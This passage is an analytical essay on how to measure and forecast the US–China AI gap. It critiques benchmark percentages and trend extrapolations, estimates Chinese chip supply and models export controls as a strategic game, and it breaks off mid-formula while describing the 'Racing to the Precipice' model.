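Many headlines give the gap as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from China's state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, reports two such figures. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American model's lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at around 3% in the autumn, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Its estimate had been 15% earlier in the year, 9% in May and 6% in June, the last reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

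The Stanford series has not fallen steadily. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports a gap of 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025, so the American lead grew slightly over the following year. The earlier figures come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce chess-style ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink every percentage without any change in the models. On a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

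Scores with a ceiling have a different problem, because the gap between them can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose an index runs from 0 to 100, both countries' scores follow the same S-shaped curve, and China is always six months behind. When the American score is 88, the Chinese score is 73. A year later, the scores are 98 and 95. The gap has fallen from 15 points to 3, about as far as Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell during 2026, although China is still six months behind. The models in Bloomberg's comparison may be far from a ceiling, in which case the fall would be stronger evidence that China is catching up, but the percentages alone can't show whether they are.

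The few autumn estimates that give the gap in months are less systematic. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was about two to three months. After the November rule on overseas data centres, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

### One extrapolation taken apart

The Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, although the usual estimates put China 6 to 12 months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found a large gap in cyberattack skills. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated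 company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 tried to work out what K3 meant for the overall gap and where the gap was heading. The analysis is unusually open about its methods, so readers can see which choices produced which answers. scaling01 fitted trend lines to two indexes, one from Epoch and one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their results on a set of benchmarks into a score out of 100. scaling01 also used Epoch's index to forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April.

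| Index and trend | Backward-looking gap on the trend (months) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, national | 2.9 | China passes the US in late 2027 |
| Artificial Analysis, single labs | – | Moonshot passes Anthropic in February 2027 |
| Epoch, national | 6.1 | China never passes the US; matches Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027 |
| Epoch, Moonshot | – | Matches Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 |
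| Epoch, Z.AI | – | Matches Mythos Preview on 31 December 2026 |

The choice of index makes the largest difference. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at those. It is much weaker at hard mathematics, and on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general capability. That seems right for forecasting, say, who will first automate AI research, but someone who worries about market share might reasonably choose the Artificial Analysis index.

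Epoch's index did not measure the gap very precisely either. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that interval is about level with GPT-5.2, and the top with GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models in December and April, so K3 could have been three to seven months behind.

Whether the trend lines ever cross depends on which is steeper, and their slopes can be close. On Epoch's index, Z.AI had been gaining 16.2 points a year, Moonshot 13.8 and OpenAI 14.3. K3 was 5.5 points below Mythos Preview. If China progressed at Z.AI's pace and the United States at OpenAI's, China would catch up in a little under three years. But Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year, and at that pace the American lead over Z.AI would grow by nearly 9 points a year. Without Mythos Preview in the data, Anthropic's pace drops to 18.1, and the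 lead would grow by only about 2 points a year.

scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis scores, because they cannot exceed 100, and straight lines to Epoch's, which have no upper limit. Both choices are sensible. A leader approaching a ceiling slows down, though, which by itself makes the follower look as if it is catching up. scaling01 checked for this by undoing the compression near the ceiling and found that Moonshot and Z.AI had still peaked at a faster pace than the American labs. The ceiling is therefore not the whole explanation. scaling01 also mentions that following may be easier than leading, that the index tests visible skills which labs can train for, that distillation helps, and that Moonshot and Z.AI are simply the two Chinese labs whose bets paid off.

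The forecast also depends on where the trend line starts. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs progressed faster than American ones only from about August to October 2025. A line that starts then will predict an early crossing, while a line that starts in 2023 will average those months with two years of slower progress. CAISI starts its trend lines at o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because models from then on work through problems at length before answering. scaling01 sees a second possible break in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 made AI agents much more useful. An analyst who started the line there would have had only eight months of data.

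The forecast dates for matching Mythos Preview are also inconsistent. Moonshot is forecast to match it on 23 December, but China as a whole only on 7 March, even though a country's best model is at least as good as the best model of any of its labs. The national trend line presumably gives a later date because it is also fitted to older, weaker records by other labs. Analysts who fit lines to both countries and companies should at least use the earlier date for the country, or explain why the company's trend is too steep to last.

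China was forecast to need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, much longer than the backward-looking gap of 6.1 months, because Mythos Preview was far above the American trend line. If the two national lines are roughly parallel, the American one would have reached the model's score of 161 only around September 2026, some five months after Anthropic launched it. The 11 months are therefore about six months of ordinary lag plus about five months by which Anthropic was ahead of the American trend. The forward-looking gap to a model closer to that trend would have been much smaller.

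scaling01 gives 90% intervals, from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 for the national forecast. These allow for uncertainty in the Chinese trend but hold the score of Mythos Preview fixed. Epoch had not tested Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own index and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, a true score of 158 would bring its central date forward to early October 2026, and 166 would push it back to early May 2027. That range of seven months is twice as wide as the interval scaling01 gives for Moonshot, and it comes only from not knowing the target.

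### One trend across several sets of rules

Even with a perfect index and an undisputed curve, the problem that Lucas identified would remain. Epoch's series begins in January 2023, so by July 2026 it covered all six sets of chip rules that preceded the November one. CAISI's shorter trend covers at least four. Some of the changes were large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the processing power of Nvidia's H200 at more than six times that of the H20. A single line through all these years describes how Chinese labs did under an average of rules that were never all in force together.

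Fitting a separate line for each set of rules would be difficult. Between April and August 2025, for example, when the H20 was first blocked and then allowed again, only a handful of Chinese models set a new national record on Epoch's index. Each score has an uncertainty of several points, more than Chinese models usually gain in a few months. Models also lag behind the rules, so those released in the summer of 2025 mostly reflect the chips labs could buy or rent before that spring.

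The analyst therefore has only one long trend to work with, the gap on Epoch's index, which has been fairly steady since Chinese models passed GPT-4. As in the invented example where China nearly doubles its home effort, a steady gap may mean either that the controls did nothing or that Chinese labs made up for what they lost. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, takes the second view, arguing that Chinese labs have kept close by using loopholes in the export rules and by distilling American models on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. AI Frontiers thinks the chip controls have done little to slow Chinese models, but allows that they may make it harder to run those models for many users. Benchmarks would not show that effect, because they measure how good a model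 is, not how many people it can serve.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If the controls never mattered, a stricter one probably won't either, and the old trend should continue. If Chinese labs kept up by renting American chips abroad and distilling American models, closing off both should widen the gap until the labs find another way to keep up. An analyst who picks one forecast is relying on evidence from outside the trend, such as how much computing Chinese firms rent.

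Extending the lines is even less informative about an American pause. scaling01's method gives each country its own line, as if Chinese progress depended only on the date. The past is described equally well by a model in which China repeats what America did about seven months earlier, or F(t) = L(t − 7). While American progress is steady, nobody can tell the two models apart, because both put China's line seven months behind America's. If American labs stop on 1 January, China draws level at the start of August under both models. With separate lines, it then takes the lead and keeps going. If China has been following, it stops there too, because it has nobody left to follow. The truth is probably in between, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a pause is safe.

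### When extending the trend works best

Extrapolation is probably still the best method available for forecasting a few months ahead under unchanged rules. Most models that Chinese labs release in the next half year will use chips they already have or rent. The trend also reflects factors that are hard to quantify in a structural forecast, such as the skill of Chinese researchers.

A useful baseline for judging a fitted trend is to assume that the next delay will equal the usual one. Epoch's average of seven months would have China matching Mythos Preview in early November 2026. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 would move that to early December, and Epoch's maximum of 14 months would move it to June 2027. Fitting curves is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than these guesses over many forecasts.

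How far ahead it is safe to forecast depends on how often the rules change. At the pace of the past four years, a forecast made in July 2026 for late 2027 was almost certain to span at least one rule change, and the rules did change four months later. Forecasts for the end of 2026 were much safer, partly because the November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers until 17 February 2027.

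That date falls between scaling01's forecasts. The central dates for Moonshot and Z.AI are in December, when most rented chips should still be available, so their results will mainly test the trend lines. The national date of 7 March comes after the deadline. Even the December dates may not give a clean test, because The Business Times reported actual or expected delays at both labs after the rule came out. If neither lab matches Mythos Preview this winter, supporters of the rule will credit it and critics of trend lines will blame the lines, but the miss alone will not show who is right.

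A fair score for forecasts made before the rule would need a few things that nobody has set up yet:

- **A fixed target.** Mythos Preview has only a converted score. Fable 5, which scores 160 on Epoch's index according to scaling01, would be a better one. Epoch's scores also shift when it re-estimates them, so the judge should fix the version in advance, along with whether a model that comes within a point counts as a match.
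- **The assumed rules.** scaling01 wrote that the crossing would come if the dynamics stayed the same, which can only mean the rules of July 2026. Whoever scores the forecast should treat it as a conditional one. It would be useful for scaling01 to publish a second set of dates that allows for the new rule, so that there are two forecasts to compare with the outcome.
- **A comparison group.** American and European labs that release open models also trail the frontier, and the rule does not restrict their access to chips. If they fall further behind in 2027 by as much as the Chinese labs do, then the leaders have probably sped up and the rule is not the main cause.
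- **More than one outcome.** The forecasts for China, Moonshot and Z.AI are nearly the same bet, and a single result says little about whether a 90% interval is the right width. A fair test would need many forecasts over different periods.

Even a clear widening of the gap would have to be interpreted carefully. If Ahmed's warning comes true and Chinese models fall nine months behind, the gap will still be well within the 4-to-14-month range that Epoch measured before the rule existed.

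## Projections built from chip supply

In a supply-side projection, analysts add up the chips that Chinese firms make, buy, smuggle and rent, convert the total into H100-equivalents and compare it with the American total. Because they count each source separately, they can estimate how the compute gap would change if one were cut. For example, Chinese labs may soon lose many of the American chips they rent abroad. A trend line can't be used to estimate the effect of that loss because it doesn't include chip counts.

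### From wafers to Huawei's chips

Estimates of how many chips China makes start with the number of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Each wafer holds many copies of a processor, called dies, and only some of them work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than 50% work at SMIC, against 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. This share, the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random, the chance that a die of area A escapes them is

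yield = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres. The same formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason.

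Even with poor yields, Huawei has enough dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of them every month. The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which comes in stacks that sit beside the dies. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips = min(good dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × share that survive packaging.

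Epoch AI therefore bases its projection on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to HBM, assigns Huawei a share, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It then compares Huawei with Nvidia.

| If Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
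| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 65% |
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power made | about 200× | about 100× |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Huawei gets much more memory by 2028, but Nvidia will by then pair each gigabyte with far more computing power, and SMIC cannot match the factories that make Nvidia's dies. The 2028 gap is 32× when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running a model than for training it.

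Huawei's output in 2026 is much higher than the table implies, because it can use memory other than Chinese HBM. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Huawei appears to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory that CXMT could already make in bulk. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 750,000 chips with the slower memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and a 910C about three quarters, so these 1.5 million chips equal roughly 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 25 times as much computing power. Counting only the chips with Chinese HBM would overstate this gap eightfold.

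Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei is also learning to stack processor layers. It is starting with its phone chips in 2026, plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, and hopes by 2031 to match the transistor density of a process that SMIC cannot run. Nvidia expects to stack layers in its AI chips in 2028.

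Many of these inputs are guesses because China has good reasons to hide its factories' capacity and yields, as the Washington think tank CSIS stresses in *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Satellite images offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from its buildings and cooling towers, and estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents now and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. Most of the increase comes from a building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill 76% of it, as reportedly happens elsewhere in the area, which gives 38,000 H100-equivalents at half an H100 per chip. The whole site holds less than a tenth of one year's output, but if domestic chip production fails to grow as projected, buildings like this one should open late.

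### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Analysts rely on company accounts, court cases and news reports to estimate the supply of chips from abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The largest part, about 1.03 million, comes from chips that Chinese firms use remotely in foreign data centres. Chinese-made chips account for about 900,000, and legal imports and smuggled chips for about 450,000 each.

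Rented chips are also the hardest to count, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia. It added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. A colleague separately estimated how much computing China's models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the ranges are so wide.

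Smuggling estimates vary almost as much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged scheme to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts, so if the rest of the server and the cooling use about as much again, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s.

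The Council on Foreign Relations estimated how much legal sales could add, assuming that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the first year's sales would have doubled ChinaTalk's total. The Council calculated that those sales would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, even if Huawei's output were twice the Council's median estimate.

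That scenario left the decision to Washington, but China's customs agents received orders to block the H200, according to the newsletter AI Central. In April the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By August there were reports that Beijing might relent, but *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, still described successful shipments as highly uncertain.

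### What each projection holds fixed

A supply-side projection can only show adaptation in the inputs that its author allows to change.

| Projection | Inputs that vary with policy | Inputs fixed by assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output to 2028 and 2030 | Smuggled HBM, in a separate scenario | Growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei's share of it, SMIC's technology, existing controls on equipment |
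| Horinger data centre to 2028 | None | Opening dates, share of racks filled, Huawei's supply of chips |
| China's compute today | None, although rented, smuggled and imported chips all depend on the rules | Allowance for undiscovered rentals, computing power of each chip |
| H200 sales | Number of H200s sold | Beijing's consent, Huawei's output with or without the sales |
| Compute gap in 2030 | H200 licences, rented chips, smuggling | A weak and a strong domestic ramp, the same two under either policy |

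Every forecast here treats Chinese chip production as a fixed input, as the second analyst in the invented example did with home effort. The table's last row shows most clearly how this affects the result.

### Four cases for 2030

Rhodium Group's ratios divide the computing capacity installed in the United States by all the capacity available to Chinese firms. For 2030, the ratios are 5 (weak ramp) and 3 (strong ramp) under the transactional policy, and 17 and 5 under strict enforcement. Dividing 100 by each ratio gives the amount of Chinese compute for every 100 units in the United States.

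| Chinese compute in 2030 (US = 100) | Weak ramp | Strong ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |

Strict enforcement leaves China with about 14 fewer units if the ramp is weak and 13 fewer if it is strong. A strong ramp adds 13 or 14 units under either policy. These amounts are rough because they are inferred from rounded ratios (a gap of 3 could be 2.5 to 3.5, or 29 to 40 units), but they show that the foreign chips at stake and the possible extra Chinese production are about the same size.

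Tightening leaves the 2030 gap unchanged, at 5, only if it causes a strong ramp where there would otherwise have been a weak one. This comparison is an inference from the rounded figures, not a finding of Rhodium Group's. Rounding alone could hide a difference of about 20% in either direction.

Tightening would have to cause nearly the whole difference between the ramps for its effect on the gap to vanish. If the ramp would be weak under loose rules and strict enforcement causes a quarter of the difference, the gap in 2030 is about 11. The gap is about 8 if enforcement causes half the difference and about 6 if it causes three quarters, which are all wider than the gap of 5 under loose rules. It is even harder for the effect to vanish if China might have a strong ramp anyway. With a 30% chance of one under loose rules, China would have 24 units on average, compared with 20 under strict rules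 that made a strong ramp certain.

Opponents of controls can reasonably reply that the gap of 17 is a poor guide, since even a modest Chinese response shrinks it a lot. They can also argue that a chip industry that has grown faster will probably keep some of its advantage after 2030, so a policy that still looks good in 2030 could look bad in 2035.

Supporters can point to the years before 2030, since strict enforcement takes the gap to 12 in 2027, compared with 7 under the transactional policy, and no new Chinese factory could respond that quickly. But a gap of 12 requires Washington to close several routes at once. Rented chips are 36% of ChinaTalk's total, so removing them alone would raise a gap of 6 only to about 9. Chinese firms might also find other places to rent. Nanos and colleagues note that these firms can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

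### Would China build as fast anyway?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that controls push China towards self-reliance, and so do several people who don't sell chips. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicting that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term", unless AI transforms things sooner. The usual argument is that controls give Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, and their money pays for better factories and chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a protected home market as one of China's two great structural advantages, for much the same reason. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei's software may improve too, because Chinese labs forced to run more of their work on its chips will find faults in its programming tools and help fix them.

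Chinese chips have gained market share in China. Nvidia had about 90% of the country's AI chip market before the controls, and TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. But the domestic share would rise if imports stopped, even if Chinese factories made no extra chips, so it is weak evidence of whether they are making more than they would have without the controls.

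Plans made years before the 2022 controls support the case that Beijing was committed to making its own chips anyway. China published a national chip plan in 2014 and set up a $26.1 billion fund to go with it, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. These plans show that Beijing wanted its own chips, but not that it would have spent as much or moved as fast without American pressure.

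Beijing's reaction to the H200 is better evidence because it shows what China did when Washington loosened export rules. If foreign chips weaken demand for Huawei's, loosening should have slowed Huawei's production growth. Beijing prevented that by closing its own market. On this reading, Huawei has protected customers under either American policy, so tightening gives it few new ones.

When Beijing turned away the weaker H20, the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was almost certainly bargaining for better chips, because China was so short of computing power. If the H200 refusal is also a tactic, Beijing might accept a more generous offer, and the ramp would depend on American policy after all. The August reports that China might ease its restrictions fit this view. But Beijing kept refusing for months after it was offered the better chip, which is a damaging way to bargain if domestic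 supply is as short as the Council believes.

The two sides may also be describing different years. The controls of 2019 to 2024 could have convinced Beijing that it needed its own chips, and it might now hold that view whatever Washington does. In that case, the early controls sped up China's chip ramp, but further tightening would add little and loosening would not undo it. Estimates based on China's response to past controls could then overstate its response to new ones.

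### What money can buy

More demand and subsidies will raise output only if they relieve the shortages, which they probably can't do in the short run. Huawei's output depends on memory, and ordering more of a product already in short supply mainly raises its price. American firms face the same problem with far larger budgets. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits how fast these firms can build data centres, and that new capacity takes years to add.

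Investment can do more to raise China's chip supply by around 2028. CXMT plans to increase production from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which mostly requires building and equipping factories. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts Chinese memory one product cycle behind the leaders, while CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, puts CXMT three to four years behind. Either lag is short enough for investment to matter this decade. SMIC plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026, and TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that tighter controls could make China commit fully to such expansion.

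China can also still import most of the machines that bond chip layers together, which Huawei needs for its stacked processors. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Export controls bar China from buying the advanced lithography machines that would let SMIC print much finer transistors, however much it spends. CSIS mentions reports that Huawei hoped to start volume production with its own version in 2027. CEIAS describes only partial prototypes, and Epoch AI expects nothing usable until after 2030. Blablová and Rahman likewise think that removing each obstacle would take years even with massive subsidies. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, it would spend over $40 billion and its output would still reach only about 11%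 of Nvidia's.

Tighter controls could also slow China's ramp in chip production. The measures in Rhodium Group's strict scenario cut off foreign chips, which raises demand for Chinese ones. But if Washington also restricted bonding machines, or the parts and servicing that keep Chinese factories running, a forecaster would have to assume a slower ramp under strict rules than under loose ones. The response depends on which controls are tightened, so no single response fits all "tighter controls."

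Chinese AI companies' smaller budgets also limit how much computing power they buy. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that computing power costs them about 60% more than it would without the controls, and that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. These estimates imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much computing power, with higher prices under the controls directly explaining a factor of only 1.6. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee that scarce capital holds Chinese labs back along with the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. If that is right, the controls also explain much of the spending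 gap, and lifting them would narrow the compute gap by far more than the price difference alone would suggest.

Tightening probably causes some of the difference between a weak and a strong ramp, but a quarter of it is a more defensible estimate than three quarters, because Beijing is already protecting Huawei's market and memory will limit output for at least another year or two regardless of demand. If the ramp would otherwise have been weak, attributing a quarter of the difference to tightening gives a 2030 gap of about 11 under strict enforcement, roughly twice the gap under the transactional policy.

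### From chips to capability

The last step, from compute to model quality, is the weakest. AI Futures Project puts the US compute advantage over China at five to one and expects China to stay three to six months behind. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the advantage at about seven to one and the lead at six to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one.

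A simple calculation shows how loose the link is. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year. If compute were all that mattered, a country with 1/R of the leader's compute would trail by

12 × ln R ÷ ln 4.2 months.

A gap of 7 works out to 16 months, about twice the lag that Wang reports. Distillation could explain some of the difference, as could the advantage of following a path others have already found.

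Another reason is that no lab has a whole country's chips. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the American ones, and it expects Beijing to try. If five American labs split their country's compute equally and China pooled all of its own, a fivefold national gap would give the Chinese project as much compute as each American lab. With a 17-fold gap, each American lab would still have 3.4 times as much. Pooling would be hard because Chinese firms compete with each other and need many of their chips to serve customers. But it would also be a response to policy that chip counts don't capture.

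Parrack expects an advantage in chips to speed up AI progress more directly as AI systems do more of the research, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. If so, the modest lags of the past few years understate the lag that a large compute gap would produce in 2030.

The largest effect in Rhodium Group's figures is the change in the compute gap from 5-fold to 17-fold when the ramp is weak. By the same formula, this adds roughly 10 months to the lag if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or about 5 months if the true lag is only half what the formula gives, as Wang's figures suggest. If compute only doubles each year, the formula gives about 21 months, because each multiple of compute takes longer to make up.

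## Models in which China's choices depend on US policy

Anyone who uses the chip-supply projections has to guess how much more China would build if the US tightened its rules. A model can estimate this by treating Chinese production as Beijing's choice and working out the best choice for Beijing under each US policy. The estimate then depends on assumptions about Beijing that nobody can check directly.

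### What the modeller has to assume

The modeller has to decide what China's leaders want. They may want to overtake American labs, to keep up with them, to stop depending on foreign suppliers, or just to use AI throughout the economy, which doesn't require the world's best model. A government that wants independence will keep building chip factories after Washington lifts an export control, while one that wants the best models soon will go back to buying from Nvidia.

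The modeller also needs a list of China's options and how long each takes. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the short-term responses are smuggling chips, renting them, and buying ones below the legal threshold, while learning to use larger numbers of weaker chips and building an independent supply chain take longer. Leaving out an option usually makes a control look more effective than it is. The modeller also needs to estimate each option's cost and how fast that cost rises as China uses the option more.

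What each side knows, and when, also matters. Beijing can read an American rule on the day it comes out, but Washington may learn about a smuggling network from a court case a year or more later. The order of moves matters too, as does whether either side can change its mind.

Most models have only two players. *The economics of compute export controls* treats the controls as a game among many countries, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each gain from selling to China while the harm to security falls on others. If those countries also respond to American policy, Washington alone cannot decide how strict the controls are.

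### A small game with a solution

In a *leader-follower game*, one player commits to a policy, the other sees it and replies, and the first chooses its policy by working backwards from the reply. The invented example in which China's pace is 0.6c + 0.4e can become such a game. Let s be the share of foreign computing capacity that Washington cuts off, and x the home effort that China adds in response. China's pace is then

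1 − 0.6s + 0.4x,

so it falls short of the American pace by 0.6s − 0.4x. Suppose Beijing wants to keep up but finds extra effort costly, and therefore chooses x to minimise

(0.6s − 0.4x)² + kx²,

where k is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = φs, with

φ = 0.24 / (0.16 + k).

As before, φ is the strength of China's response, but here it follows from Beijing's goals and the cost of effort, k. With k = 0.08, φ is 1. If k is four times as large, φ is 0.5. However small k becomes, φ stays below 1.5, the value at which the response would cancel the control, because a government that only wants to keep up has no reason to do more than that.

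Suppose Washington gains one point for each hundredth it takes off China's pace and loses 50s² points through lost sales and other harm from the control. If φ = 1, China slows by 0.2s, so Washington's payoff is 20s − 50s², which is highest at s = 0.2. An official who assumes that China won't respond maximises 60s − 50s² and chooses s = 0.6, three times as much.

| Washington's assumption | Share cut off (s) | Expected payoff | Payoff if φ = 1 | Payoff if φ = 0.5 |
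|---|---|---|---|---|
| China won't respond | 0.6 | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| φ = 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| φ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| φ is 1 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

If the two values of φ are equally likely, the official who ignores China's response gets 0 on average, and the one who allows for it without knowing its strength gets 4.5. Knowing φ exactly would raise the average only to 5, so with these numbers most of the benefit comes from accepting that China responds.

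The answer s = 0.2 also depends on Washington keeping its word. Once Beijing has settled on x = 0.2, Washington could raise s to 0.6 and get 10 points instead of 2, because the increase would no longer provoke more effort from Beijing. If Beijing expects this, it will prepare for s = 0.6 from the start, and Washington will end up with −6, the same result the naive official got, even though both sides understand the game perfectly.

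American policy does not look much like a commitment. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes pressure to loosen controls, because chip companies lose billions in sales and the government has little to offer them in return. The federal government's share of American research and development funding fell from 65% in 1960 to 19% in 2024. China stockpiles equipment whenever the rules are lax. Bloomfield and Gordon suggest tax credits for the firms that lose sales, so that strict controls can last. This would probably make the controls more effective, but it would also give China more reason to build its own chips.

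In this game a control always slows China, even if it isn't worth the cost. In some other models, controls can backfire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises one by Jiho Yoon and colleagues, who found that very strict controls can speed up the rival's own innovation, while lenient ones let evasion persist. They favour moderately strict controls, with compliance costs that firms can manage.

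A control can backfire if home effort is all-or-nothing. Suppose Beijing can't add a little effort, but can pay a fixed cost of 0.04 to build a full domestic supply chain, which raises e from 1 to 2. It still wants to keep up, and doesn't mind getting ahead. Without the supply chain it loses (0.6s)², so it builds once s passes one third. China's pace is 0.82 at s = 0.3 and 1.16 at s = 0.4, which is faster than with no control. Whether chip production works this way is an engineering question, and Washington would also need to know roughly where the threshold is.

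### Races, pauses and coercion

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the version in which every team knows every other team's capability. A team's capability is how fast it could go without precautions. Each team then picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and watching a rival win safely is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. (This e has nothing to do with home effort.)

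With two teams, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would be its chance of winning without disaster. If it doesn't, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can afford safety of at most

s = Δ/e,

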